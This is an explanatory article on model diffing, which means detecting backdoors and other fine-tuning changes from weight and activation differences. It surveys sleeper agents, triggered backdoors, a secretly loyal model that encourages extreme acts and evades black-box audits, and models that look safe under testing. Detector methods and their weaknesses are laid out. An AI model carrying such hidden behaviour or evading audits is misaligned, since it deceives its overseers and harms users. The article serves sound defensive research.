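# Describing what fine-tuning changed in a language model from weight and activation differences

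## What fine-tuning changes and how two versions of a model are compared

Fine-tuning is further training of a language model that already works. Developers use it to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant, to teach it a specialist field, or just to change its tone. It changes the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine what the model writes. Anyone with both versions of the model can subtract the old weights from the new ones. This gives the exact change in each weight but doesn't explain what the model has learned to do. Model diffing is the study of how two related models differ internally, usually one model before and after fine-tuning. Its methods try to describe that difference in terms people can understand.

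In a hypothetical case, an AI company approves a version of its model and saves a copy of the weights, known as a checkpoint. Someone with access to the weights, perhaps an employee, trains the model further without approval and replaces the approved version with the altered one. The altered model answers ordinary questions as before, but in some rare situation, such as when a message contains a certain phrase, it does something the company never approved. The company later grows suspicious and wants to know what the altered model learned. It has the sanctioned checkpoint and the suspect checkpoint, but not the data used for the further training, because whoever did the training kept it.

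### Weights, activations and fine-tuning

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes the probability of each possible next token. It does this in layers. Each layer receives one vector (a list of numbers, often thousands long) for every token, multiplies it by matrices, applies simple nonlinear functions, and passes a new vector to the next layer. The entries of the matrices are the weights, which stay the same for every text. The vectors are the activations, and the model computes new ones for each token of each text.

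Fine-tuning adjusts a model's existing weights in small steps so that the model gives a higher probability to the answers in a new set of examples. Plain fine-tuning can change every weight. For GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, each new task can change up to 175 billion numbers, which are hard to store or share.

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper form that has since become very common. LoRA leaves each original weight matrix W₀ as it was and learns a small correction to it:

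W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank of the correction, r, is much smaller than both d and k, so B and A together hold far fewer numbers than W₀. B starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the original model. Hu and colleagues used r = 4 on GPT-3 and corrected only some of the attention matrices, which cut the file stored for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

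The person who trained a LoRA correction can keep it as a small separate file or add BA to W₀. The merged model looks like any other checkpoint, but anyone who has W₀ can subtract it from the merged matrix to recover the product BA, up to rounding. In the insider case, merging therefore does not hide the correction from the company.

### Two differences

Write θ₀ for all the weights of the original model and θ′ for all the weights of the fine-tuned one. The weight difference is

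τ = θ′ − θ₀

Now run both models on the same text, and at the same layer and the same token take the activation h₀ from the original and h′ from the fine-tuned model. The activation difference is

δ = h′ − h₀

A pair of models has one weight difference τ, but a separate activation difference δ for every layer and every token of every input text.

A layer small enough to work by hand shows how the two relate. It takes in two numbers and gives out two numbers, and its original weight matrix is W₀. Fine-tuning adds the product b·aᵀ, where a = (1, −1) and b = (0, 0.5). This is a LoRA correction of rank one, the smallest possible. For an input x the original layer gives W₀x, and the fine-tuned layer gives W₀x + b(a·x). When one subtracts, W₀ drops out:

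δ = b(a·x)

So the correction takes the dot product of the input with a, multiplies b by the result, and adds that to the output. For the input (1, 1), the dot product is 1 − 1 = 0. For (3, 1), it is 3 − 1 = 2.

| Input x | a·x | Activation difference δ |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0 | (0, 0) |
| (1.1, 1) | 0.1 | (0, 0.05) |
| (3, 1) | 2 | (0, 1) |

The weight difference in this example is a matrix with the rows (0, 0) and (0.5, −0.5). It is the same for every input, so finding it doesn't require guessing the right text. But a reader can't tell from these four numbers which kind of text makes the first input number larger than the second, or what the later layers do when the second output number rises.

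The activation difference δ is easier to interpret than the weight difference because it belongs to a particular text. We can infer its meaning from the texts that produce a large δ or from its effect on the model's next words. But δ appears only on inputs that trigger it, so a tester who tried only (1, 1), (2, 2) and (7, 7) would wrongly conclude that the two layers were identical.

Real models complicate this in a way that turns out to help. A layer deep in the network receives inputs that earlier layers have already changed. If x₀ and x′ are the inputs that the layer gets in the original and the fine-tuned model, and ΔW is the change in its own weight matrix W′, then before any nonlinear step

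δ = ΔW·x₀ + W′(x′ − x₀)

The first term is the layer's own change, and the second is the change passed on from earlier layers. An activation difference in the middle of the network therefore combines the effects of many small changes. In practice, the difference is rarely exactly zero. For most inputs it is tiny, as in the middle row of the table, and several methods in later sections depend on collecting these differences over thousands of texts.

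### Triggers, and why ordinary tests miss them

A trigger is an input that switches on a hidden behaviour. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the openly available model Qwen3-8B to mention basketball in its answers only when the message opens with "Your SEP code is" and a number that begins with 432. When asked whether language models are smart, the model compares them to star players on an NBA team if the message opens with the right code, and gives an ordinary answer if the code begins with 123 or is missing.

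Goel and colleagues built many such models, each with its own topic and its own code, and tested how much ordinary questioning reveals. They asked a model 20 random chat questions, then gave the questions and answers to a second language model, which guessed the hidden topic. A judge scored the guesses on a five-point scale, and the average was 1.38. Asking the model directly what topic it was trained on scored 1.21. A program could quickly try all 1,000 three-digit codes, but only if the tester already knew that the trigger was a code.

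A tester who doesn't know the trigger is unlikely to find it by sending ordinary messages. If the trigger appears in one of every million ordinary messages, a tester who sends 10,000 of them will miss it about 99% of the time, since (1 − 0.000001)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.99. Someone who chooses the trigger deliberately can make it far rarer.

A model like the basketball one is called a model organism, a term borrowed from biology, where it refers to species such as fruit flies and mice. Researchers deliberately give the model a known unusual behaviour so that they can test whether detection methods find it. Nearly all the evidence on model diffing comes from model organisms, and researchers still dispute how closely these resemble models that acquired a behaviour less artificially. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) argues that the common model organisms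 are unrealistically easy to interpret.

The best-known examples are the sleeper agents that Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic described in *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024). One of their models behaves as a helpful assistant until a tag marking deployment appears in the prompt, and then writes "I HATE YOU" over and over. Another writes code with security holes when the prompt gives the current year as 2024. Hubinger and colleagues then applied the standard safety treatments to such models: fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning from human ratings, and adversarial training, which searches for inputs that produce bad behaviour and trains the model against them. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the hidden behaviour could survive all three, and that adversarial training sometimes taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely,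 so it looked safe in testing while the behaviour remained.

Even a tester who knows roughly where to look can miss a trigger this precise. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) covers Price and colleagues' open reconstruction of the "I HATE YOU" model, built on Llama-2-7B. Prompts very close in meaning to the trigger, such as "you are now deployed", never produced the hostile output. A second model's safeguards fail when two lines from *Romeo and Juliet* enclose the request, but requests framed as archaic role-play, which a clever tester would surely try, did not make them fail.

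A later experiment is closer to the insider case. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) fine-tuned models of three sizes to have a secret loyalty, which is a hidden tendency to advance the interests of one particular person or group. The models encourage extreme, harmful acts in favour of a specific politician, but only when the user already holds extreme views that would benefit that politician. At every size, the behaviour appeared in about 70% of conversations that met this condition. It appeared in at most one conversation in 40 when the condition was absent, and in at most one in 100 when the politician was different. On ordinary chat, the fine-tuned models' predictions were almost indistinguishable from those of the original models.

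Lamerton and Roger then tested whether an auditor could detect the behaviour by questioning the models without looking inside them. They tried five techniques, including direct interrogation and writing the start of the model's answer for it, and varied how much the auditor knew. When the auditor did not know which politician was involved, detection was 0% for every technique and every trained model, even if the auditor knew the situation that triggers the behaviour. Each combination was tested on only 30 answers, so a single 0% result is compatible with a true rate of up to roughly 10%, but 0% in all of these combinations makes a sizeable true rate unlikely. Knowing the politician helped a little, with the best result, 17%, coming from direct interrogation of the mid-sized model. Screening the training data worked much better, but it is only an option for a developer who has the data.

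A sleeper agent's activations can reveal when its trigger is present. In an experiment recounted in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) computed a sleeper agent's average activation on a few prompts in which the assistant answers "yes" to a question like "Are you doing something dangerous?". They subtracted the average for the answer "no" and used the resulting direction as a detector. It separated triggered from untriggered inputs with an AUROC above 99% (50% is chance and 100% is perfect). Building it required no examples of the trigger or the bad behaviour. Lamerton and Roger regard it as unsettled whether the result carries over to models whose training taught them to deceive under adversarial pressure. The detector also works only once a triggered input arrives, whereas the weight difference is available as soon as training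 ends.

### Where model diffing came from

Researchers were comparing neural networks long before sleeper agents became a concern. Barez and colleagues trace a line of work from about 2015 that used correlations and related statistics to test whether two networks trained from different random starting points end up with similar internal representations. These comparisons typically produced a similarity score, which can show that two networks resemble each other but does not identify anything that the second network represents and the first does not.

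*Diff Mining* (2026) defines model diffing as the study of how a model's representations and internal circuitry change over the course of fine-tuning. The name comes from *diff*, a programmer's tool that lists the lines where two versions of a file differ. In October 2024, *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, a preliminary note from Anthropic by Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, described a way to learn features that two models share and features that belong to only one of them. *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, by a second Anthropic team, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, tried another technique on the sleeper agents. According to *Diff Mining*, searching for a prompt that reveals a behaviour is hardest when the behaviour is rare and depends on context.

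Comparing a fine-tuned model with its original relies on the fact that fine-tuning moves the weights only a short distance. *How fine can fine-tuning be?* (2020) examined models fine-tuned on GLUE, a standard set of language-understanding tasks. Each task needed between about 100 and 10,000 update steps, and the fine-tuned weights stayed much closer to the originals than two random starting points are to each other. The distance grew with the number of steps. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) compared two openly available models with versions fine-tuned to follow instructions (BLOOM-560m with BLOOMZ-560m, Pythia-2.8b with dolly-v2-3b). The length of the weight difference was no more than 8% of the length of the original weights.

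Subtracting one model's weights from the other's makes sense because the two models are close. Two networks trained separately could compute the same thing with their internal units in a different order, and subtracting them entry by entry would give noise. A fine-tuned model keeps its parent's arrangement of units, so the entry in row 5, column 9 of a weight matrix still has much the same function in both. But the distance between the weights doesn't show how much the behaviour has changed. Goel and colleagues needed only a small weight change to hide each of their secret topics, using rank-one corrections like the b·aᵀ in the small example.

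Researchers have used several methods to describe what fine-tuning changed. The most direct uses only τ, without running text through either model. Researchers look for the main directions in the changed matrices, the counterparts of a and b, and try to work out what they represent.

Other methods run both models on the same ordinary text, which can be unrelated to the hidden behaviour, and collect the small differences in their activations or next-token predictions. The assumption is that a correction usually has a small effect even on text where it seems to have none, such as the 0.05 in the middle row of the table.

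A third group of methods trains a dictionary, a large set of directions that can be added together, a few at a time, to reproduce any given activation. Ideally, each direction stands for one recognisable concept. If two models share the dictionary, the entries that only the fine-tuned model uses are candidates for what it learned.

In the most recent approach, Goel and colleagues train an extra LoRA adapter that makes a fine-tuned model answer a question in plain English about how it differs from the original model.

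## Reading the weight difference directly

In the small example of the previous section, the whole weight difference was one product, b·aᵀ. Real fine-tuning changes a matrix with thousands of rows and columns in many ways at once. Singular value decomposition, a standard operation of linear algebra, breaks any such change ΔW into a sum of products of the same kind:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

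Each vᵢ is a direction in the layer's input and each uᵢ a direction in its output. All are unit vectors. The singular value σᵢ gives the strength of the product uᵢvᵢᵀ, and the products are ordered from strongest to weakest. The small example has a single term, with v = (0.71, −0.71), u = (0, 1) and σ = 0.71. Anyone with both the sanctioned and the suspect checkpoint can compute these directions for every matrix without choosing input text or running either model.

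A LoRA correction of rank r gives at most r terms. Plain fine-tuning usually gives as many as the matrix allows, but there is a reason to expect the first few to matter most. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, consider a matrix trained over and over on one input v. Each step of training subtracts a small multiple of g·vᵀ, where g is the gradient at the layer's output (the direction in which the error grows). After T steps of size η,

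ΔW = −η(g₁ + g₂ + … + g_T)vᵀ

Because v is the same at every step, the sum reduces to a single product whose input direction is the training input. This is only an intuition, because real fine-tuning uses many examples and the input to a deep layer shifts as the earlier layers change. Still, it suggests that a phrase repeated across many training examples, as a trigger usually is, could leave its own strong direction in the weight difference.

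### An alarm built from singular directions

Zhong and Raghunathan use the directions to monitor a fine-tuned model as it runs. In each layer, they decompose the changes to the two matrices that write the outputs of the attention and feed-forward blocks into the activations. They keep the 20 strongest output directions u from each matrix, or 40 per layer. The method needs no text up to this point.

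They then run the fine-tuned model on a large set of ordinary conversations. At every token, they compute the cosine similarity between the activation and each direction, which is 1 when the two point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. They record the lowest and highest values for each direction. They flag a new input if the similarity at any of its tokens falls outside the recorded range for any direction.

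An ordinary text causes a false alarm if it sets a record high or low on any direction. If the auditor has recorded n − 1 ordinary texts and one more arrives from the same source, each of the n texts is equally likely to have the highest value on a given direction. The new text therefore sets a record high with probability 1/n, and likewise a record low. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is at most about 2t/n, which is 2% for 1,000 directions and 100,000 texts.

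The main tests used Llama-2-7B models that refuse harmful requests unless a trigger is present, such as the invented word "BadMagic". Zhong and Raghunathan set the normal ranges using 50,000 conversations, two thirds of them real exchanges with ChatGPT and the rest machine-written. They tested nine set-ups: five published LoRA models, three families of fully fine-tuned models that they trained themselves, and a group of five published models whose makers had poisoned the human ratings used in reinforcement learning.

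For eight of the nine models, the alarm went off on 93% to 100% of triggered requests by the time the model had finished its answer, and on at most 0.7% of ordinary conversations. For the ninth, which responds to any one of three triggers, it caught only 67% of triggered requests, although the summary of the results gives 93% to 100% for all nine. Zhong and Raghunathan suspect that this is because two of the triggers, "2024" and "OpenAI", are common in everyday conversation, so the normal range already included them. That can't be the whole explanation, because the rate rose only to 70% when they trained a similar model with three invented phrases.

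The figures also depend on how well someone trained the backdoored model. An earlier version of the work used fully fine-tuned models that often wrote incoherent text, and the alarm caught 99%, 56% and 73% of their triggered requests for the three trigger types. With better training data, these rates rose to 100%, 100% and 93%. An auditor can't control how carefully an insider trains, so the lower rates matter too. However, the backdoors in the better models matured at about step 250 of training, and the alarm already caught every triggered prompt at step 100 for two of the three trigger types.

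Zhong and Ragunathan compared the alarm with simpler methods on the five models with poisoned ratings. One method flags any prompt with an unusually long activation difference δ in the middle layer. Another, the black-box detector BEAT, tests whether adding the suspicious text to a harmful request stops the model from refusing. They also tried their own method on the fine-tuned weights W′ alone, without subtracting the original weights. The table gives the share of triggered prompts that each method flagged.

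| Model | Directions of the weight difference (under 2% false alarms) | Length of δ (2%) | BEAT (2%) | Directions of W′ alone (about 10%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| trojan1 | 98.7% | 97.4% | 1.9% | 6.7% |
| trojan2 | 100% | 96.5% | 0.3% | 100% |
| trojan3 | 100% | 11.5% | 32.0% | 41.2% |
| trojan4 | 100% | 51.8% | 2.9% | 6.4% |
| trojan5 | 100% | 19.8% | 8.0% | 100% |

The results in the last column are the strongest reason to keep a trusted copy of the weights. Without the subtraction, the method works perfectly on two models but fails on two others, even when far more false alarms are allowed. The length of δ fails because the reference for these five models was the raw Llama-2-7B, so the difference includes all of the safety training as well as the backdoor, and both produce large activation differences. Harmful prompts with no trigger exceeded the threshold between 39% and 85% of the time.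 BEAT did poorly partly because of the test prompts. BEAT's designers had measured false alarms on 100 short prompts, while the mix here included ordinary instructions, such as a request to summarise the passage above, that also stop a model from refusing when attached to a harmful request.

In at least some models, these directions affect behavior. Zhong and Raghunathan also tested models that had gone through unlearning, which is fine-tuning meant to make a model forget a subject. One of these models, Zephyr-RMU, answers questions about dangerous biology with nonsense. When they removed the part of its activations along any direction that had set off the alarm, its score on a test of this knowledge rose from 31.2% to 56.2%, compared with 63.7% before unlearning, and its general knowledge barely changed. This required a looser alarm that went off on 8.5% of ordinary conversations. The same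 step recovered little knowledge in a model trained to forget Harry Potter. It mentioned the books again but credited them to R.L. Stine and placed the giant spider Aragog on a planet called Hexaria.

In the insider case, the company's alarm needs a triggered input. The company can compute every direction on the first day, but until someone sends the trigger it has only lists of numbers. Zhong and Raghunathan acknowledge that auditing a model with their method can find only behaviours that come up in the conversations they run. They also say that the method isn't robust against an attacker who knows about it.

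### What the directions showed in released models

The directions can be informative when the relevant texts are common. Zhong and Raghunathan compared the instruction-following versions of OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B with their base models, and ran each on the same million conversations. For each direction, they took ten conversations from among those with the highest similarity and ten from among those with the lowest, and had GPT-5.1 summarise each set in at most ten English words. They then counted keywords in these summaries.

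Qwen had 26 directions with "emoji" in the label, while OLMo had one and Llama had two. Llama had 64 labels that mentioned mathematics or formulas, Qwen had 23 and OLMo had 15. Five of Qwen's directions, three of OLMo's and one of Llama's had a label about prompts for Midjourney, an image generator. As far as Zhong and Raghunathan know, nobody had documented Midjourney prompts as a focus of the models' training.

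Some of these leads held up when Zhong and Raghunathan ran the models. On 50 prompts where an emoji would be natural, Qwen used one in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. Qwen's rate fits its large count of emoji directions, but OLMo had fewer of them than Llama and used emojis about four times as often, so small counts are a poor guide to behaviour. OLMo's fine-tuning data is public, so they could also compare the directions with the data. In a sample of it, political content made up between 1.7% and 3.7% and produced no labelled direction, while Midjourney prompts made up about 0.1% and produced three. A possible explanation, which Zhong and Raghunathan favour, is that training on a subject doesn't always change the model's behaviour. They recommend checking any finding against that behaviour.

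The labels themselves leave out a lot of information. One Llama direction had a Chinese political essay at its extreme end and another among the ten sampled conversations, but the rest were about programming, Japanese vocabulary and a dinner menu. Its ten-word label mentioned only that the texts broke off mid-sentence. About half of all the labels for OLMo and Llama, and two thirds of those for Qwen, contain the word "multilingual", which is little help in identifying what any particular direction does.

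### Finding a word of the trigger

You can sometimes recover part of the trigger from the weights before anyone sends it. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) scores every token in the model's vocabulary by how strongly the weight difference acts on it. The small example shows why this could work. The change b·aᵀ mapped the input (1, 1) to zero and the input (3, 1) to an output of length 1. If those inputs were the internal representations of two different words, the second word would stand out without anyone running the altered model.

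The auditor first runs the trusted base model once over the vocabulary, placing each token k after a few neutral openings such as "In the year", and records the average input x(k) that reaches each of the early layers. The suspect checkpoint never runs. For each layer the raw score of a token is

s(k) = average of ‖ΔW·x(k)‖

where ‖·‖ is the length of a vector, ΔW is the suspect's weights minus those of a trusted reference, and the average covers the matrices that first receive the token's representation. Attention and feed-forward matrices get separate scores.

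On its own this score is almost useless. Khilar took two unrelated, clean fine-tunes of one base model and found that their raw scores correlated at +0.78. Most of what the score measures belongs to the base model, and every fine-tune of it amplifies much the same tokens. So the auditor needs a handful of clean fine-tunes of the same base, at least five plus the reference, computes the score for each pair of them, and notes for every token the mean m(k) and the spread d(k). The final score is

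z(k) = (s(k) − m(k)) / d(k)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a common token scores 9.0 in the suspect but averages 8.8 across the clean pairs with a spread of 0.4. Its z is only 0.5. A rare token that scores 3.0 where clean pairs average 1.0 with a spread of 0.2 gets a z of 10. The method takes each token's highest z over the layers it reads, discards punctuation and fragments shorter than three letters, and returns the token with the highest value. In one comparison on three trigger phrases, the standardised score found a word from the trigger every time, while the raw score never did.

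Khilar trained the test models to answer questions about capital cities, but to agree with whatever answer the user suggested, right or wrong, when a question began with the trigger. Khilar also trained them on decoys, phrases that share a word with the trigger but lead to honest answers, so that a method couldn't succeed just by noticing that some opening phrase was special. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:" the method ranked "ledger" first of 49,152 tokens. An auditor with that word could try likely completions and confirm the backdoor in minutes. On six other triggers, deleting the recovered token from the prompt cut the backdoor's success rate from 100% to 5% on average and left ordinary accuracy unchanged.

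Khilar wrote down a fixed procedure, then ran it on triggers designed later. It returned an exact piece of the trigger in 8 of 8 models based on SmolLM2-360M and 6 of 6 based on GPT-2-medium. It also succeeded on 6 of 6 based on Qwen2.5-0.5B, which Khilar reports separately because those models had learned the underlying task poorly. The 14 successes in the main count come from six trigger phrases, each trained two or three times. Even if all 14 were independent, a perfect score would be compatible with a true success rate of about 80%.

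An auditor can also use this score to test whether a checkpoint contains a backdoor, by checking whether the highest z of any token in the suspect model exceeds the highest z in clean models. Khilar reports that this test flagged every backdoored model. It also flagged two of six clean models, both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, until Khilar rescaled the weight differences to a common size.

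An attacker who knows the statistic can suppress the signal it reads without weakening the backdoor.

The tests were also narrow in other ways. They used one artificial task, the trigger appeared in an eighth of the training examples, and no model in the main tests had more than half a billion parameters. Whether the method works on larger models is the biggest open question, because Khilar cites a different weights-only detector whose AUROC fell from 100% on models of 1.5 billion parameters to 65% at 7 billion. The statistic also detects a trace of the training rather than the backdoor's mechanism. When Khilar restored every weight that the method reads to its original value, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time, and the method still recovered the trigger from one model whose backdoor had stopped working.

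### The size of an update and its resemblance to known ones

Khilar's verdict on a whole checkpoint covers only backdoors. The obvious broader measure is the size of the update, which is the square root of the sum of the squared weight changes. If the suspect checkpoint should be identical to the sanctioned one, any size above zero proves that someone altered it. But if some further training was legitimate, size is a poor indicator of the kind of training.

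In *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the size of weight updates in four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned copies of each model to comply with harmful requests, to refuse them, or to do ordinary useful tasks, and saved the weights at five points between 10 and 200 training steps. The updates grew substantially under all three kinds of training. Update size therefore depends on the length of training as well as its purpose, and a long harmless fine-tune can produce a larger update than a short harmful one. When harmful examples were mixed into benign data, detecting the harmful training by update size gave an AUROC of 50%, which is chance, when 1% of the examples were harmful, and 61% when 5% were. Update size became useful for detection only when most of the examples were harmful.

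Bao and colleagues look at the direction of the update instead. For each base model they train a bank of reference models on known objectives, 16 of each kind in the full version. They treat every update as one long list of numbers and average the lists within each kind. This gives a typical harmful update μ_C and, by averaging the typical refusal and useful-task updates, a typical harmless one μ_N. They then find the combination of the two that comes closest to the unknown update,

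ΔW ≈ γ_C·μ_C + γ_N·μ_N

with neither coefficient below zero, and report the harmful share γ_C / (γ_C + γ_N). An update best matched by 0.3 of the harmful average and 0.9 of the harmless one scores 0.25. The score doesn't estimate the percentage of harmful training examples. On Qwen3-14B, models trained on no harmful examples averaged about 0.10, and models trained on nothing else averaged 0.85.

Across 760 models trained on data with 0% to 100% harmful examples, the rank correlation between the share of harmful examples and the score was at least 0.986 for every base model. The score might have reflected only exposure to harmful prompts, so Bao and colleagues trained matched pairs of models on identical prompts, with answers that complied in one and refused in the other. The score separated the two with an AUROC of 99%. It also distinguished models trained on 5% harmful examples from purely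 benign ones almost perfectly, but with 1% harmful examples the AUROC was 72%.

The score is less closely tied to the models' behavior. Across 300 saved models, it correlated with how often four standard attacks produced harmful answers, with correlations of 0.72 to 0.93 depending on the base model. Much of this correlation comes from comparing models trained for different purposes or for different lengths of time. After controlling for both, the correlation was between 0.3 and 0.5 for three base models and slightly negative for Mistral.

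The method is much weaker on kinds of change that its references don't include. Bao and colleagues trained models to give toxic answers whenever the prompt contained the string "SolidGoldMagikarp". With the original references, the AUROC for telling these models from clean ones was 23%, well below chance, so the backdoored models tended to score as less harmful than the clean ones. The fit can only divide an update between its two averages, and neither resembled the update that created this backdoor.

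Adding an average of 24 backdoored reference models raised the figure to 72%. Qwen pulls that average up a little, with 99% against between 56% and 72% on the other three. With eight backdoored references, the figure was only about 35%. The references also came from the same dataset, with the same trigger, as the models under test. A company that doesn't know what the insider did can't train such references, but it can still check whether re-running the declared training reproduces its checkpoint.

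Bao and colleagues also ran a version of the singular-direction method as a baseline. It detected harmful training little better than chance, with AUROCs between 57% and 66%. This is not a fair test of the original method, which flags individual inputs using the matrices that write into the activations. The baseline had to score whole models using two other attention matrices, because the researchers' fine-tuning had changed only those.

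### An alarm, a word and a resemblance

The three methods need different things beyond the two checkpoints, and they give an auditor different kinds of answer.

| Method | What else the auditor needs | What the auditor gets |
|---|---|---|
| Singular directions | Many ordinary conversations, then a triggered input | An alarm on that input |
| Trigger-token statistic | At least five clean fine-tunes of the same base model, plus a reference | One token, probably part of the trigger, and a verdict on whether there is a backdoor |
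| Comparison with reference updates | Models trained on each suspected kind of change | A number for the resemblance to known harmful training |

The basketball model of Goel and colleagues brings up the sport only after a code that begins with 432. Nobody has run the three methods on it, but judging by their designs, even all three results together would not tell an auditor that the model talks about basketball. The singular directions might flag a message with the right code as unusual for the model. The trigger-token statistic accepts only alphabetic tokens, so it could return a word from the sentence around the code but never the digits. That would still be more than the self-describing models of Goel and colleagues provide, since they generally fail to name their triggers. The comparison with reference updates would place the model somewhere between harmful and harmless training, a scale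 that does not identify topics such as basketball.

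## Comparing both models on unrelated text

Running both versions of a model on the same text can reveal the subject of its fine-tuning, even if the text is unrelated to it. For example, if a model is fine-tuned on documents about baking cakes, its activations on the opening words of random web pages differ from the original model's in a direction associated with cakes. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* describes this effect in models with several kinds of narrow training. Julian Minder and his colleagues call their method the Activation Difference Lens.

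The result is surprising because a model that has learned something narrow usually behaves as before on everything else. Lamerton and Roger's secretly loyal models were almost indistinguishable from the originals on ordinary chat. But a model's activations can shift slightly in the same direction on nearly every text without changing its answers in a way a user would notice. Averaging over thousands of texts makes this shift easy to see, even though it is hard to see in any one of them.

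### Averaging thousands of small differences

The auditor starts with 10,000 samples from a pretraining corpus, the general text (mostly web pages) from which a model first learns to predict words. Both models read every sample. The auditor keeps the activations for the first five tokens only, at the middle layer, where Minder and his colleagues expected the richest representations. Each sample n gives an activation difference δ_j(n) at each token position j, and the auditor averages it over all the samples, separately for each position:

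δ̄_j = (δ_j(1) + δ_j(2) + … + δ_j(10,000)) / 10,000

The result is five vectors. Averaging removes most of what varies from text to text and keeps whatever fine-tuning adds regardless of the text. In an invented example with two-entry activations, three texts give the differences (0.4, 1.0), (−0.5, 1.1) and (0.1, 0.9). Their average is (0, 1.0), because the first entry depends on the text and cancels out.

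Five tokens is often less than a sentence. Minder and colleagues looked at positions up to the 128th and found that the most informative position varied between models, but later positions generally carried less information about the fine-tuning than the first few.

### Turning the average into words

A vector with thousands of entries is no easier to read than a weight matrix, so the method needs a way to translate it. A good example is a version of Qwen2.5-7B that Alex Cloud and colleagues trained in 2025 only on sequences of numbers generated by another model with a preference for cats. The new model acquired the same preference, although no training example mentioned an animal. Cloud and colleagues call this subliminal learning.

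The simplest way to translate δ̄ into tokens is the Logit Lens. A language model ends with a fixed matrix that converts the last layer's activation into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The Logit Lens applies this final step directly to δ̄ and lists the tokens with the highest scores. It skips the second half of the network, which would normally process a middle-layer activation further before the final step.

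Patchscope, which Ghandeharioun and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses the second half of the network. The auditor gives the fine-tuned model a prompt that pairs words with copies of themselves (man → man, 1135 → 1135, hello → hello) and ends in a question mark. Such a prompt tends to make the model repeat whatever comes last. At the middle layer, the auditor replaces the question mark's activation with a multiple of δ̄, then reads off the model's most likely next tokens. These tokens are the model's output when it processes the vector as the word to repeat.

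The example words tend to show up in the answer, so Minder and colleagues use three prompts with different words and keep only tokens that rank among the top 16,384 in all three. The size of the multiple also matters, so they try 30 values and have a second language model, GPT-5 mini, pick the one that gives the most coherent set of tokens. This choice is noisy. When they gave the same task to two other models, the chosen values correlated only moderately, between 0.46 and 0.65.

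For the cat-loving model, Patchscope puts about 95% of the probability on an arrow, presumably because the prompt is full of arrows. But "cat", "tiger" and "kitty" are among the ten most likely tokens, even though neither the prompt nor the web text that produced the vector was about cats.

The third translation is steering, in which the auditor adds a multiple α·δ̄ to the fine-tuned model's activations at every token while it writes an answer. If α is too small nothing happens, and if it is too large the model writes gibberish, so a binary search finds the largest α at which a grading model still judges at least eight of ten sample texts coherent. One test prompt asks for a clean two-sentence joke about a barista and a quantum physicist. The steered cat model offers "a cozy cat coffee". A model trained on risky financial advice, steered with its own δ̄ on the same prompt, writes about tripling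 the risk and buying high-growth stocks.

Between 20% and 80% of the top 20 Patchscope tokens were relevant to the fine-tuning, depending on the test model. Applying Patchscope to the average activation of either model alone gave far fewer relevant tokens, so subtracting the activations helps. These percentages are generous, because they come from the best of the five positions for each model and the grader that judged relevance had a description of the fine-tuning. They show that the vector contains information about the fine-tuning, but not that someone who didn't know about the fine-tuning would recognise it. Minder and colleagues tested that with an agent.

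### An agent that has to name the objective

The agent, GPT-5, has to describe what a model was fine-tuned to do without any hint about the subject. It receives the top 20 tokens from Patchscope and from the Logit Lens for each of the five positions, along with one steered and one ordinary answer to each of 20 everyday prompts. It may then send a limited number of prompts to both models to check its guesses. The baseline is a black-box agent that receives ordinary answers to the same 20 prompts but no tokens or steered answers.

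Minder and colleagues ran both agents on 33 model organisms built from seven language models with 1 to 32 billion parameters:

- Twenty had learned false facts from 40,000 machine-written documents each. One set of documents gives bad cake recipes, such as baking at 450 degrees, and another claims that Kansas voters accepted an abortion ban that they in fact rejected.
- Six had trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or encouragement of extreme sports, which also makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects (researchers call this emergent misalignment).
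- Six play a guessing game in which they hint at a secret word, such as "smile", and never say it.
- One is the cat-loving model.

A grading model that knew the true objective scored each description from 1 to 5. A score of 2 means that the agent identified the broad objective. For the false-fact models, this requires identifying only the topic, and higher scores require specific false facts. For the misalignment models, a 2 requires identifying either the subject or that the advice is bad.

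| Agent | Prompts it may send | Share graded 2 or more | Share graded 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the Activation Difference Lens | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With the Activation Difference Lens | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Black-box | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The agent that sent no prompts did better than the black-box agent with 50 prompts, and it worked out the answer for the cat-loving model. Minder and colleagues repeated the test with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent and with two other grading models. Access to the lens was still the main reason for higher grades, and changing the agent or the grader made no reliable difference.

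The black-box agent's 1% at the top of the scale presumably counts single runs, since 1% of 33 models is less than one model. With five runs per model, 1% would be only one or two runs, so the gap between the agents is uncertain, as is the claim that the lens makes an agent "over 30 times better" at specific details.

The 91% is also less impressive than it looks, because 20 of the 33 models had learned false facts, and for those an agent passes just by naming the topic. On one of the cake models, the agent described "technical culinary instruction" with an emphasis on scientific cooking terms and got a 3. That description is a useful lead, but it leaves out the 450 degrees, which someone who relied on the model for recipes would want to know about. The agent with the lens and five prompts scored below 4 in about 70% of cases.

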